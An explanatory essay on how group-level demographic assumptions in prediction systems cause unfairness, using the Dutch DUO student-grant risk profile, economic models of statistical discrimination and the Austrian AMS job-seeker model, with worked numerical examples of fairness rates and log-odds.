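# Group-Level Demographic Assumptions in Prediction Systems: How They Cause Unfairness and How to Check for It

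## How prediction systems treat people as members of groups

Institutions use prediction systems to make decisions about people when they cannot observe what they need to know. An employer cannot see how an applicant will perform next year, and a benefits agency cannot see who sleeps at a registered address. So employers, hospitals, welfare agencies and lenders score people and act on the scores. A prediction system's model is the formula that turns facts about a person into a score. The system also includes a rule for acting on the score, the staff who apply that rule, and the institution that grants or withholds the job, the treatment or the money.

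Almost every prediction system scores a person using what happened to other people who share some of that person's characteristics, or what a designer supposed would happen to them. When those characteristics are demographic, or closely tied to demographic ones, the system contains a group-level demographic assumption, which makes its judgement of a person depend on what people believe or have recorded about that person's group. The assumption may be true on average but false for that person, or false even on average. Leaving it out can also do harm because the same blood test result, for instance, can mean different things in different populations.

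### One student's record

Students in the Netherlands who live away from their parents receive a larger grant than those who live at home, and some students claimed the larger grant without moving out. Between 2012 and 2023, the national student-finance agency, DUO, scored recipients on their risk of doing this. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) includes the full points table, so anyone can work out a student's score by hand.

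The score is based on a student's type of education, her age, and the distance between her registered address and her parents' address. Suppose a 21-year-old lives three kilometres from her parents and takes a vocational course at one of the two lowest levels. Her age and distance together give her 65 points, which are multiplied by 1.2 for her type of course, making 78. (This assumes that the ages on file agree; a further correction applies when they don't.) If she were at university, the multiplier would be 0.8 and her score 52. DUO's "medium" risk band ran from 40 to 59 and its "high risk" band from 60 to 79, so the type of course alone moves her from medium to high risk. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) contrasted an 18-year-old vocational student living around the corner from the parents with a 22-year-old university student who had moved across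 the country. On the points table, the younger student can score 120 and the older one 12.

In machine learning, software fits a model's weights to a target, the recorded outcome that the model is supposed to predict. DUO's model had no such target. Its designers set the weights by hand, relying on "experiences" and "common sense", according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024). DUO's past findings would have been a poor target anyway, because they were a loose measure of abuse. After a change in the law in 2011, DUO no longer had to prove that a student lived with her parents, only that it was plausible that she did not live where she said. Karima, a former student whom Amnesty interviewed, had never lived with her parents during her studies, but DUO recorded her as abusing the grant after she forgot to update an old Belgian address in one register.

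After students were scored, caseworkers looked mainly at those in the top three risk bands, so the university student with 52 points could still be checked further, but was less likely to be. Caseworkers then picked some students for an unannounced home visit by a private contractor. If DUO decided against the student, it reclaimed about €2,000 for each year and could add a fine of up to half the excess grant, or up to all of it for a repeat case.

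### Counting the results

To tell whether a system like this treats two groups differently, we need counts for each group. The figures below are invented and assume we know where every student really lived. DUO never had this information.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misusing the grant, flagged | 60 | 40 |
| Misusing the grant, not flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Entitled to the grant, flagged | 90 | 135 |
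| Entitled to the grant, not flagged | 810 | 315 |
| All students | 1,000 | 500 |

Four rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Base rate | all misusers ÷ all students | 100/1,000 = 10% | 50/500 = 10% |
| Selection rate | all flagged ÷ all students | 150/1,000 = 15% | 175/500 = 35% |
| True positive rate | flagged misusers ÷ all misusers | 60/100 = 60% | 40/50 = 80% |
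| False positive rate | flagged entitled students ÷ all entitled students | 90/900 = 10% | 135/450 = 30% |

Misuse is equally common in both groups, yet the system flags members of group B more than twice as often. An entitled student in group B is three times as likely to be falsely accused as one in group A. The system also catches a larger share of group B's misusers, so someone who looked only at the true positive rate might correctly report that it "works better" for group B by that measure. But the true positive rate doesn't count the 135 entitled students in group B whom the system falsely flags.

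A "positive" means only that the system predicted the thing it looks for, which may be welcome or unwelcome to the person. In fraud detection, a positive is bad news. If the table were relabeled "invited to interview", a selection rate of 35% would become an advantage. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make the same contrast between a résumé screen and a criminal court in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. In the screen, a false positive makes a little extra work for the employer, while a false negative can end a candidate's chances. In court, a false positive can keep someone locked up. Interpreting any of these rates therefore requires knowing what a positive does to the person who receives it. Which of the rates should be equal across groups is a separate and contested question.

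In real data, most of the true outcomes are usually missing. Holstege and colleagues studied 298,882 students but had true outcomes only for the 3,179 whose cases DUO staff had reviewed by hand. The score had helped determine who was reviewed, so those students are unlikely to resemble the rest. The auditors therefore compared selection rates, which can be calculated without true outcomes.

### How a demographic assumption gets in

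An assumption about a group can enter a system by four routes:

- The group is an explicit input, as when the Dutch tax authority's model for childcare-benefit fraud included the criterion "non-Dutch nationality".
- A segment of people gets a rule or a model of its own, as when DUO multiplied vocational students' points by 1.2 or 1.1 and university students' points by 0.8.
- A proxy carries information about the group, as distance from the parental home did about migration background.
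- One pooled model serves everybody and fits the largest group best, as when a clinic predicts diabetes complications with a single formula for all ethnicities.

Explicit inputs are the easiest to find because they appear in the list of variables. Austria's public employment service, for example, included sex in its model for scoring job-seekers. Segment rules can also be found in the documents, although the people who write them may not think of them as demographic. DUO treated type of education as a sign of who was likely to have left home, but Amnesty International regards it as a marker of socio-economic status.

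Proxies take more work to check for, because a criterion that looks neutral can still affect mostly one group. Holstege and colleagues cite a 2012 judgment in which the Court of Justice of the European Union found that pension rules disadvantaging part-time workers discriminated indirectly, since more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women. In the DUO data, students were more likely to have a non-European migration background if they were on vocational courses, were aged 23 or over, or lived within ten kilometres of their parents. Age alone had the opposite effect from the other two criteria, because the points table gave older students lower scores. But students with a non-European background were strongly over-represented among those aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometre of their parents, a combination that scored 100 points before the education multiplier. The auditors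 also used a program to sort the 2014 students into clusters based only on the three criteria. In the cluster that fared worst, 50% of students were "high risk" and an estimated 41% had a non-European background, compared with 3% and 10% in the cluster that fared best. Checking the inputs one at a time would have shown this pattern less clearly.

A pooled model applies one formula to everyone, which amounts to a demographic assumption that groups do not differ. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call the resulting error aggregation bias. Their example is HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, whose levels differ in complex ways across ethnicities and between the sexes. If the same reading indicates different risks in two populations, a single formula cannot fit both well. When one population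 supplies most of the data, the formula will mostly fit that population's pattern. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) makes the same point about clinical decision support. Suresh and Guttag note that even when both groups are equally represented, a single model may suit neither. Deleting the demographic attribute does not help, because the error comes from treating different relationships as if they were the same. A general instruction to "remove demographics" is therefore too simple, since removing them can fix an unwanted explicit input but can also cause a pooled model's errors.

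### Harms of allocation and of representation

Judging people by their group can cause two kinds of harm, which Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach distinguished in 2017. An allocative harm is the loss of a good or an opportunity, such as a job, a loan or a course of treatment. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) gives the example of high-achieving pupils at schools in poor areas who receive lower grades because the grading relies on their school's average. A representational harm is the portrayal of a group in a demeaning, stereotyped or erasing way. A stereotype is a generalisation about a social group that someone applies to its individual members.

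One system can do both kinds of harm at once. Suresh and Guttag describe a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often beside African American names. If a lender turns an applicant down because of these advertisements, the harm is allocative. Even if no lender sees them, they spread the stereotype to everyone who searched. DUO's multiplier also did both kinds of harm. It raised vocational students' chances of a house visit and put into an official formula the idea that such students cheat more. Tahira, another of the five former students Amnesty International interviewed, said that learning of it made her feel "like I'm stupid". Interviews with five people who all say that DUO wrongly accused them cannot show how common this feeling was, but they do show that the insult was separate from the financial harm.

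Representational harm is much harder to measure. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for assessing models, concentrates on allocation and on differences in how well a system works for different people, "since these are easiest to measure" (*Fairness in Machine Learning*). According to the same page, even positive stereotypes do harm, because they create expectations based on outward characteristics. Researchers have not agreed on what to count as representational harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) compares classifications that place the harm in a system's output with one that places it in the effect on the world. Erasure is especially hard to measure because, as *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) notes, it often consists of something being absent. An auditor has to decide what should be there before noticing that it is missing.

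### Why the model is the wrong place to stop

The rates computed above describe flags, but it was the visits, repayments and fines that harmed students. Selbst and colleagues argue more generally that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that a model is only one component of such a system. They therefore consider it a category error to call a model fair by itself. People call fairness sociotechnical because it depends on the people, institutions and setting around the technology as well as on the technology.

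"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five mistakes, which it calls traps. The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system over which fairness is supposed to hold. The paper's example is the risk score that American judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A vendor might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some percentage at certain thresholds. But judges do not follow the scores consistently. A judge who occasionally departs from them shifts the effective threshold and weakens the guarantee, which may become worthless if she departs from the scores more readily for some kinds of defendant.

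Testing whether a score selects groups at equal rates can miss disparities that caseworkers introduce afterwards. Suppose a repaired score for student grants flags 15% of each of two invented groups, 150 students in A and 75 in B. Caseworkers then drop anyone in student housing, which was one of DUO's real grounds for exclusion. If that removes two thirds of the flagged students in A and one third of those in B, each group receives 50 visits, a rate of 5% for A and 10% for B. Something like this seems to have happened at DUO, in addition to the disparity in the score itself. According to Amnesty International, the criteria for manual selection probably correlated with race as well, and nobody had ever evaluated how the contractors carried out their visits.

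The portability trap is the reuse of a tool in a setting it was not designed for. Fairlearn gives the example of a model built to screen applicants for nursing jobs that is then used for jobs in information technology, where the required skills and the balance of men and women differ. Selbst and colleagues add that even two court jurisdictions may have local concerns too different for a tool to transfer between them. They also doubt the usual technical fix, which treats a new context as a statistical shift in the data. Such methods can adjust for a different mix of defendants but do little to account for a different view of the court's purpose.

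A system can also develop this problem without being changed, if the population it is applied to changes. In 2015 a new law turned the grant into a loan for new students in higher education, and DUO's checks eventually covered only vocational students. DUO considered adjusting the profile but decided against it. The formula had been designed to rank vocational students against university students, and it kept giving extra points to the lowest vocational levels even though the population no longer resembled the one it was designed for.

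The remaining traps are treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness, ignoring how people change their behaviour once a tool is introduced, and assuming that the solution must involve technology. In 2023, after the press reported possible discrimination, DUO's minister tried a non-technical solution by stopping the use of the profile and ordering random checks instead.

Selbst and colleagues argue that an analysis of a system should include at least one social element as well as the technical one, though they concede that no analysis can include everyone who is involved with the system. They did not run an experiment, but some field evidence supports their argument. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2018 study by Stevenson of risk assessment in Kentucky, which showed that evaluating the tool in isolation had produced highly unrealistic ideas of its benefits and consequences.

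### The case for formal measures

Measurement is still necessary. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, accept much of the criticism but defend formal definitions of fairness as diagnostic tools. A measure can document a pattern that an institution denies or has never noticed. They cite Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that commercial facial-analysis products performed significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin, after which Microsoft and IBM reported improvements. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, go further, arguing that the field underrates well-defined measures. They argue that small, undetected biases can grow as people and systems learn from each other, and that most existing measures were built for a single attribute with two values, which is too crude for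 race, age or religion. They want both better measures and more attention to society, and see no conflict between the two.

The DUO case suggests that counts by group are more useful for establishing unfairness than general remarks that fairness is contextual. Employees and lawyers had raised concerns about bias for years, to little effect. In 2023 journalists asked 32 lawyers about their clients and found that 367 of 376 students who had contested DUO's decisions had a migration background. The number was striking but weak proof, since students who hire a lawyer are not a representative sample of those DUO checked. Proof required counts of the whole population by origin, which Statistics Netherlands eventually supplied. The minister then told parliament that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought", Erasmus Magazine reported. The government had already apologised for indirect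 discrimination; it later promised to reverse the decisions based on the profile and set aside €61 million for compensation. The Dutch data protection authority also found a breach of European data protection law, according to DataGuidance.

Abebe and colleagues themselves give the main caution, which is that a measure of disparity can become a target. American regulators treat it as strong evidence of discrimination when one group's selection rate falls below four fifths of another's. They intended the threshold as a warning, but some employers now aim to keep the ratio above 80% while neglecting other forms of bias. Selbst and colleagues point out that in law the ratio is only the start of the inquiry. The employer may still show that the test relates to the job, and the complainant may respond that a less discriminatory test would have worked as well. The two camps therefore disagree less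 than they seem to. A large gap in the rates anywhere in the system is good evidence that something needs explaining, but a small gap in the model's scores is much weaker evidence that the system is fair, because a caseworker applying a list of exclusions can widen the gap again.

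## How a group average can become a self-sustaining stereotype

An official may give vocational students extra risk points only because she thinks that, when she knows little about a student, the record of similar students is better than nothing. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means using a visible characteristic, such as race or sex, as a stand-in for a relevant one that the decision-maker cannot observe. The theory shows how far unequal treatment can go without hostility, and how an average that starts as a summary of what a group has done can end up shaping what its members do next.

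### Pulling a score towards the group mean

The economist Edmund Phelps proposed the basic model in 1972. An employer wants to know an applicant's true quality but sees only a test score, which equals the true quality plus random error. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write the employer's best estimate as a weighted average:

estimate = γ × test score + (1 − γ) × group mean

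The weight γ (gamma) is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality rather than error. It ranges from 0 for a worthless test, which gives everyone the group mean as their estimate, to 1 for a perfect test, which makes the group drop out of the formula.

Suppose γ is 0.6 and two applicants both score 70. One belongs to a group with a mean of 60, the other to a group with a mean of 50.

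- First applicant: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66
- Second applicant: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62

If the employer interviews everyone with an estimate of at least 65, only the first applicant gets an interview. The second would have needed a score of 75, while the first needed just over 68. A more reliable test narrows the gap between their estimates, which are 69 and 68 at a reliability of 0.9.

Two groups with the same mean can also fare differently if the test measures one of them less reliably. Aigner and Cain mention evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. Suppose two groups have a mean of 60, and γ is 0.6 for one and 0.3 for the other. A score of 80 then becomes an estimate of 72 in the first group and 66 in the second, while a score of 40 becomes 48 and 54. In the less reliably measured group, high scorers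 get lower estimates and low scorers get higher ones, so the group's average estimate is the same. But when there are few jobs, only the people with the highest estimates are hired. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe a model by Cornell and Welch in which the more reliably measured group comes close to getting every job as the number of candidates per job rises.

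Aigner and Cain concluded that statistical theories probably explain little of the discrimination in labour markets. In Phelps's model, each group's average pay matches its average productivity, which they do not count as economic discrimination between the groups. However, their analysis mostly takes workers' skills as given.

### Beliefs that come true

If people can choose how much to train, the employer's formula affects that choice. Fang and Moro describe a 1983 model by Lundberg and Startz in which workers choose their training before they take the test, and the amount worth choosing is proportional to γ, the weight on the test score. A worker whose score counts for 0.3 of her estimate gains half as much from improving it as one whose score counts for 0.6, so she trains half as much. As a result, groups that start with the same abilities end up with different averages. This still happens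 only if the test works less well for one group.

Kenneth Arrow, another economist, showed in 1973 that even this difference is unnecessary. In his model, an employer must pay to find out whether a worker is skilled. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100 and each test costs 10. If half of a group is skilled, the employer tests two people for every skilled worker she finds and can afford a wage of 80. If only a quarter is skilled, she tests four and can afford 60. The lower wage gives members of that group less reason to acquire the skill, which can keep the skilled share at a quarter. Fang and Moro object that workers in this model who know they will fail the test, and so earn nothing, should never apply for the skilled job.

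Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, built a tighter version. In their model, wages are fixed, and the employer decides only who gets the better job. They modeled job assignment rather than pay because unequal pay for the same work is flagrantly illegal and fairly easy to detect, while unequal promotion is subtler. The employer sees each worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker has trained. The following invented figures illustrate the argument.

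| Test result | Trained workers | Untrained workers | Trained ÷ untrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 30% | 5% | 6.0 |
| Middle | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Low | 20% | 70% | 0.3 |

Suppose the employer gains as much by promoting a trained worker as she loses by promoting an untrained one. If she believes half of a group has trained, she should promote anyone whose result is more likely for a trained worker than for an untrained one, which means anyone with a middle or high result. If she believes only a quarter has trained, she expects three untrained workers for every trained one. A result must then be at least three times as likely for a trained worker as for an untrained one, so she should promote only workers with a high result.

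Workers consider these standards when deciding whether to train. Where a middle result is enough, trained workers have an 80% chance of promotion and untrained workers have a 30% chance. If the better job is worth €10,000 to a worker, the extra 50 percentage points make training worth €5,000. Where a high result is required, the chances are 30% and 5%, so training is worth €2,500. Suppose that in both groups a quarter of people can train for €2,000, another quarter for €4,500, and the rest only for more than €5,000. Half of the group that the employer thinks well of will train, but only a quarter of the other group will. These choices make both of her beliefs correct, although the groups started out identical.

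Employers in this case judge the group correctly, so Aigner and Cain's argument about competition does not apply. They argued that employers who misjudge a group should lose out to rivals who judge it correctly. The argument is also of little relevance to a benefits agency, which has no rivals. A single worker cannot escape the stereotype by training, because the employer's standard depends on the share of her whole group that has trained.

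Coate and Loury then asked whether requiring equal promotion rates would break the circle, and proved that it can but doesn't always. In the example, 55% of the favoured group gets promoted. If this group is large enough that the employer keeps its standard unchanged, she can reach 55% in the other group only by promoting everyone with a high or middle result and about a fifth of those with a low one. Trained workers in that group then have an 84% chance of promotion and untrained workers 45%, so training is worth about €3,900. That is too little for people whose training costs €4,500, so the share who train stays at a quarter and the employer's low opinion stays correct. If training cost them €3,500, they would train under the same rule, and the stereotype would disappear. Anyone checking a system should therefore not take equal selection rates as proof that a stereotype is gone.

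These models prove that a self-fulfilling stereotype is possible, but they do not measure how common it is. Fang and Moro note that most of them explain why inequality persists, but not how it began or which group ends up worse off. In Coate and Loury's model, neither group's outcomes depend on the other's, so the favoured group would lose nothing if the other caught up. Moro and Norman dropped this assumption in a 2004 model where firms need both simple and complex work. In that model, more training in one group lowers the reward for training in the other, so the favoured group may lose if the other catches up.

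### Outcomes that nobody observes

The employers in these models know what share of each group has trained, but real institutions often learn outcomes only for the people they selected. A lender, for example, never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Suppose that, in the example of the applicants who scored 70, the employer is wrong about the second group, and its true mean is also 60. Applicants from this group still need a score of 75 to reach an estimate of 65. Those who score exactly 75 will have an average quality of 69, four points higher than predicted. This gap is evidence of the mistake, but the employer will notice it only if she compares predictions with results separately for each group. If she only checks that recruits are good enough, the system will seem to work well. If nobody in the group ever scores 75 or more, she will have no results to compare.

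The problem takes a different form in policing and fraud detection, because officials find cases only where they look. Suppose one person in ten breaks a rule in each of two districts. Inspectors check 300 people in the first and 100 in the second, and find 30 cases and 10 cases. A system that allocates next year's checks in proportion to the cases found will again send three quarters of them to the first district, and the same split will repeat every year. Dividing cases by checks shows that the rate is 10% in both districts, provided that inspectors pick people in the same way in each.

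Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, gives the crime-prediction system PredPol as a real example. He cites a 2021 investigation by Sankin and others, which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. Baumann describes this as reinforcing biased policing. A feedback loop would likely produce this pattern, but so could records that were biased from the start. Telling the two apart would require tracking predictions and arrests over time.

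A model trained to replace DUO's hand-set formula would have had the same problem, because the old score had helped to choose the cases with known outcomes. DUO's later random checks help here because they produce outcomes for students whom the score would have passed over.

### Exaggerated and mistaken beliefs

The employer in Phelps's model knows the correct group means. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) argues that ordinary people's beliefs about groups may not be means. In its model, which builds on Kahneman and Tversky's psychology, people judge a group by giving too much weight to the types that are more common in it than in a comparison group. Such a stereotype has a "kernel of truth" because it starts from a real difference, but it exaggerates it.

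Suppose that 2% of students on one kind of course misuse a grant, against 1% on another. Misuse is twice as common in the first group, while honesty is almost as common as in the second (98% against 99%). Misuse therefore distinguishes the first group and comes to mind as typical of it, even though nearly all its students are honest. Bordalo and colleagues find that such distortions are particularly strong when groups are similar. Their model also implies that people overreact to news that confirms a stereotype and ignore news that contradicts it, though a stereotype can change if new information changes which trait is most distinctive. A designer who sets weights by intuition, as DUO's did, has no protection against these errors, whereas fitting the weights to representative data would give some.

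*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed empirical work on discrimination in economics from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of the papers considered mistaken beliefs. Most papers tried to distinguish statistical discrimination from "taste-based" discrimination, in which the decision-maker simply dislikes a group. The omission matters because a mistaken belief can look like dislike. If both groups have a mean of 60 but an employer believes that one has a mean of 50, she will mark its members down by four points at every score. An investigator who assumes that her beliefs are accurate will find no statistical reason for the penalty and will attribute it to prejudice.

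The two explanations call for different remedies. Bohren and colleagues report that inaccurate statistical discrimination decreased when they gave people accurate information. Information alone would do little to reduce discrimination based on dislike, and it would not change the behavior of the employer in Coate and Loury's model, whose beliefs are already accurate.

### What people learn from a system's outputs

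A system's outputs can also reinforce a stereotype by changing the beliefs of people who see them. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In one experiment, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it classified sets as "more sad" 65% of the time. They then had 50 new participants judge further sets, showing them the model's classification after each judgement. These participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the model, 56.3% on average while working with it, and 61.4% in the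 last block of trials. They gave each answer before seeing the model's classification of that set, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased over time. This was partly because the human answers were less biased and partly because of how the answers were labeled. When the researchers labeled the model's answers as another person's, participants' bias still grew, but only to 55.3% in the last block.

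Two tests by Glickman and Sharot help explain why the model exaggerated a three-point bias. When they retrained it on correct answers, altered just enough to make 53% of them "more sad", its bias was also three points. When they used random answers with the same slight tilt, it called every set "more sad". This is an extreme case of Phelps's formula. When the evidence about a case is worthless, the guess most likely to be right is the most common answer overall, and a model that always makes this guess turns a 53% majority into a 100% one. Prediction systems with weak information about individuals run the same risk.

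In a further experiment, on social judgements, the researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the results, though only 44.3% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race. Participants saw six faces at a time, of men and women from three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Before seeing the generated pictures, 100 participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time. After viewing each set of pictures for a second and a half, they did so 38.2% of the time. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effect lasts.

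*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports a comparable experiment, completed by 459 Americans, that used Google's image search. One group searched for pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each, and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. The other group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before making the same estimates. In the first group, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.5 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man.

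That figure overstates the pictures' effect, because participants chose which picture to upload, and someone who already thinks of an occupation as young and female may well choose a young woman. The control group gives a better estimate. Its members already guessed that people in occupations they associated with women were 2.15 years younger, and searching for pictures widened this gap by a modest 0.84 years. Text generators may also reinforce this stereotype, since ChatGPT made women 1.6 years younger than men in résumés that the researchers had it write in June 2024.

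None of these participants was a caseworker reading risk scores. A professional with a file in front of her may be harder to sway, but she may also see such scores every day for years. The experiment with faces is the closest match, because it measured how people judged new cases before they saw the model's answer. If caseworkers learn in the same way, their judgement will be a poor check on the system, because they will have learned some of its errors.

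### The defence that a model only reports reality

A group difference in a model's output is sometimes absent from the real population, even though people who build or use these systems often say the model did not invent it. According to the US census, there is no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, yet women look younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos that Guilbeault and colleagues analysed. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google's images showed the men as older. The first check on a model said to reflect reality is therefore whether its output matches an independent record.

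The defence has some force when the difference is real, because ignoring a true average makes predictions worse. Suppose the group means really are 60 and 50, and the employer replaces both with 55 to treat everyone alike. Both applicants who scored 70 now get an estimate of 64, which is on average two points too low for the first group and two points too high for the second. Aigner and Cain add that judging people by their "own" characteristics differs less from judging them by group than it seems to, because a test score also places a person in a group, everyone with that score. Accurate outputs can also help people make better judgments themselves. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, and those who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate.

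But an estimate that is right about a group on average can be wrong about most of its members. Suppose that true quality in each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among applicants from the second group who score 70, the estimate of 62 is exactly right on average, but about 32% have a true quality of 65 or more, and the employer turns all of them away. Among applicants from the first group with the same score, about 44% fall short of 65, and she interviews every one. If we compare one of these applicants from each group, the one she rejects is better about a third of the time. She has made the best use of her information, and a more reliable test would prevent many of these mistakes. These error rates do not settle whether people have a moral claim to be treated as individuals.

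The defence is weakest on the consequences of acting on a prediction. Coate and Loury's employer correctly predicts that a quarter of one group has trained, but she would also have been right if she had started out believing that half would train. She cannot learn this from her records, because they contain only the results of the standard she applied. To find out, she would have to lower the standard for some workers, or pay for their training, and see what they do. An accurate prediction also doesn't settle how to respond to it. An employment agency that expects a group to struggle can offer its members more training or less, and either choice will affect the figures it uses for its next prediction.

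## Describing the decision and the population: the Austrian job-seeker model

Whether a prediction hurts anyone depends on what the institution does with it, so a check of a prediction system should begin with a written description of the decision. Four questions cover most of it:

- What does the score decide, and what do people on each side of a threshold receive?
- Whom does the institution score, and using which data?
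- What mistakes can the system make, and whom does each one hurt?
- What would happen to the same people without the system?

The Austrian job-seeker model shows why the decision and the population both need describing. In late 2018 the country's public employment service, the AMS, began a pilot of AMAS, a system that predicted each job-seeker's chance of finding work. The published model lowered the predicted chance for women, which critics called discrimination. But a lower predicted chance would have meant more support for some women and less for others, and the version for young adults raised women's predicted chances.

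### What the score decided

AMAS made two predictions about each job-seeker. The short-term one was the chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term one was the chance of at least 180 days within two years. AMAS used both to sort job-seekers into three groups.

| Group | Rule | Planned treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High chance | Short-term chance above 66% | Less support, since they would probably find work anyway |
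| Middle | Everyone else | The full range of support |
| Low chance | Long-term chance below 25% | Supervision by an outside provider and less support from the AMS |

In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), Allhutter, Cech and colleagues studied the policy and technical documents behind this plan. They report that the AMS justified it by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes had not significantly improved the prospects of people in the high and low groups, so the money would do more good in the middle group.

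Accounts differ on how much the low group stood to lose. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, write that this group would receive no support measures from the AMS itself. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press report on a later court case, the group kept access to 90–95% of measures and lost only expensive specialised training. An auditor would have to settle this before measuring anything, because a person wrongly given a low score loses far more under the first account than under the second.

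### Whom the agency scored

The AMS handles about 1.2 million cases a year, and no single model covered them all. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) documents the method for Synthesis Forschung, the company that built it. The main model applied to people whose social insurance records had no gaps over the previous four years. People with gaps, such as recent migrants, young people and parents returning to work, needed other models, because a gap does not show whether someone had failed to find work in Austria or had not been looking for it there.

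The AMS ended up with separate models for four populations: people with complete records, people with fragmented ones, people with a "migration background", and young adults. It recalculated job seekers' chances at up to 12 points during a spell of unemployment. With two predictions for each population at each point, there were 96 models in total.

The share of people in the low group varied widely between the models. Among cases with complete records, it was 4% on the first day of unemployment, 45% among those still open after a year, and 65% among those still open after two years. Among people with a migration background, it was 31% after six months. In Vienna, 29% of people with fragmented records would have started in the low group on the day they registered. A check of only the main model on the first day of unemployment would have missed most of this variation.

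According to Allhutter and colleagues, the AMS told Austria's equal treatment ombud that people under 25 would keep full support whatever group the system put them in.

### How the model calculated a chance

Holl and colleagues published one equation, for the short-term chance of people with complete records at the start of a case. It is a logistic regression, which adds up a number for each characteristic and then converts the total into a chance between 0 and 100%. The total is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the total is x, then:

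chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The calculation starts from 0.10, the value for a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, no education beyond compulsory schooling and a background in service work. He has no health impairment, lives in a region with a favourable labour market, and has worked for most of the past four years without registering as unemployed. This value gives him a 52% chance. If he had completed an apprenticeship, the model would add 0.28, raising the value to 0.38 and his chance to 59%.

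These are some of the other numbers:

| Characteristic | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---:|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 |
| Aged 30–49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Unemployed in one of the past four years | +0.65 |

The model subtracted five times as much from a job seeker's score for being 50 or over as for being a woman. Earlier unemployment raised the predicted chance of finding work, probably because many people who register repeatedly are seasonal workers who soon go back to work.

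The care variable, which applied only to women, is the most explicit demographic assumption in the equation. A father looking after three children alone had the same score as an otherwise identical man with none. In the documentation, Holl and colleagues count 81,000 possible combinations of characteristics, which is correct only if sex and care duties together have three values: man, woman with care duties and woman without them. If men could have care duties too, there would be 108,000 combinations.

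The equation simplifies the system. Achterhold and colleagues note that the AMS actually grouped people who shared the same characteristics, a procedure called stratification, and that it never disclosed the exact method. The −0.14 is therefore good evidence of how the system treated women in general, but it may not be the exact difference between a particular woman and a comparable man.

### One penalty, two opposite effects

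Suppose a 27-year-old man has non-EU citizenship, was briefly unemployed in one of the past four years, and otherwise matches the model's baseline man. His log-odds are 0.10 + 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.70. A woman with the same record has log-odds of 0.56.

The second pair below is hypothetical. The published equation covers only the short-term chance, so the example assumes that the long-term model had the same penalty for women.

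| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the upper threshold** | | |
| Log-odds | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Short-term chance | 66.8% | 63.6% |
| Result | High group, less support | Middle group, full support |
| **Near the lower threshold (hypothetical)** | | |
| Log-odds | −1.00 | −1.14 |
| Long-term chance | 26.9% | 24.2% |
| Result | Middle group, full support | Low group, less support |

In the first pair, the penalty helps the woman, and the man could complain that he lost support because of his sex. In the second pair, the woman loses support because of her sex. If the woman in the first pair also had care duties, her log-odds would fall to 0.41 and her chance to 60.1%, while a man with the same duties would stay at 66.8%.

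The penalty changes the result only near a threshold. It leads to different treatment for a woman and a comparable man if his chance is between 66% and about 69%, at the upper threshold, or between 25% and about 28%, at the lower one.

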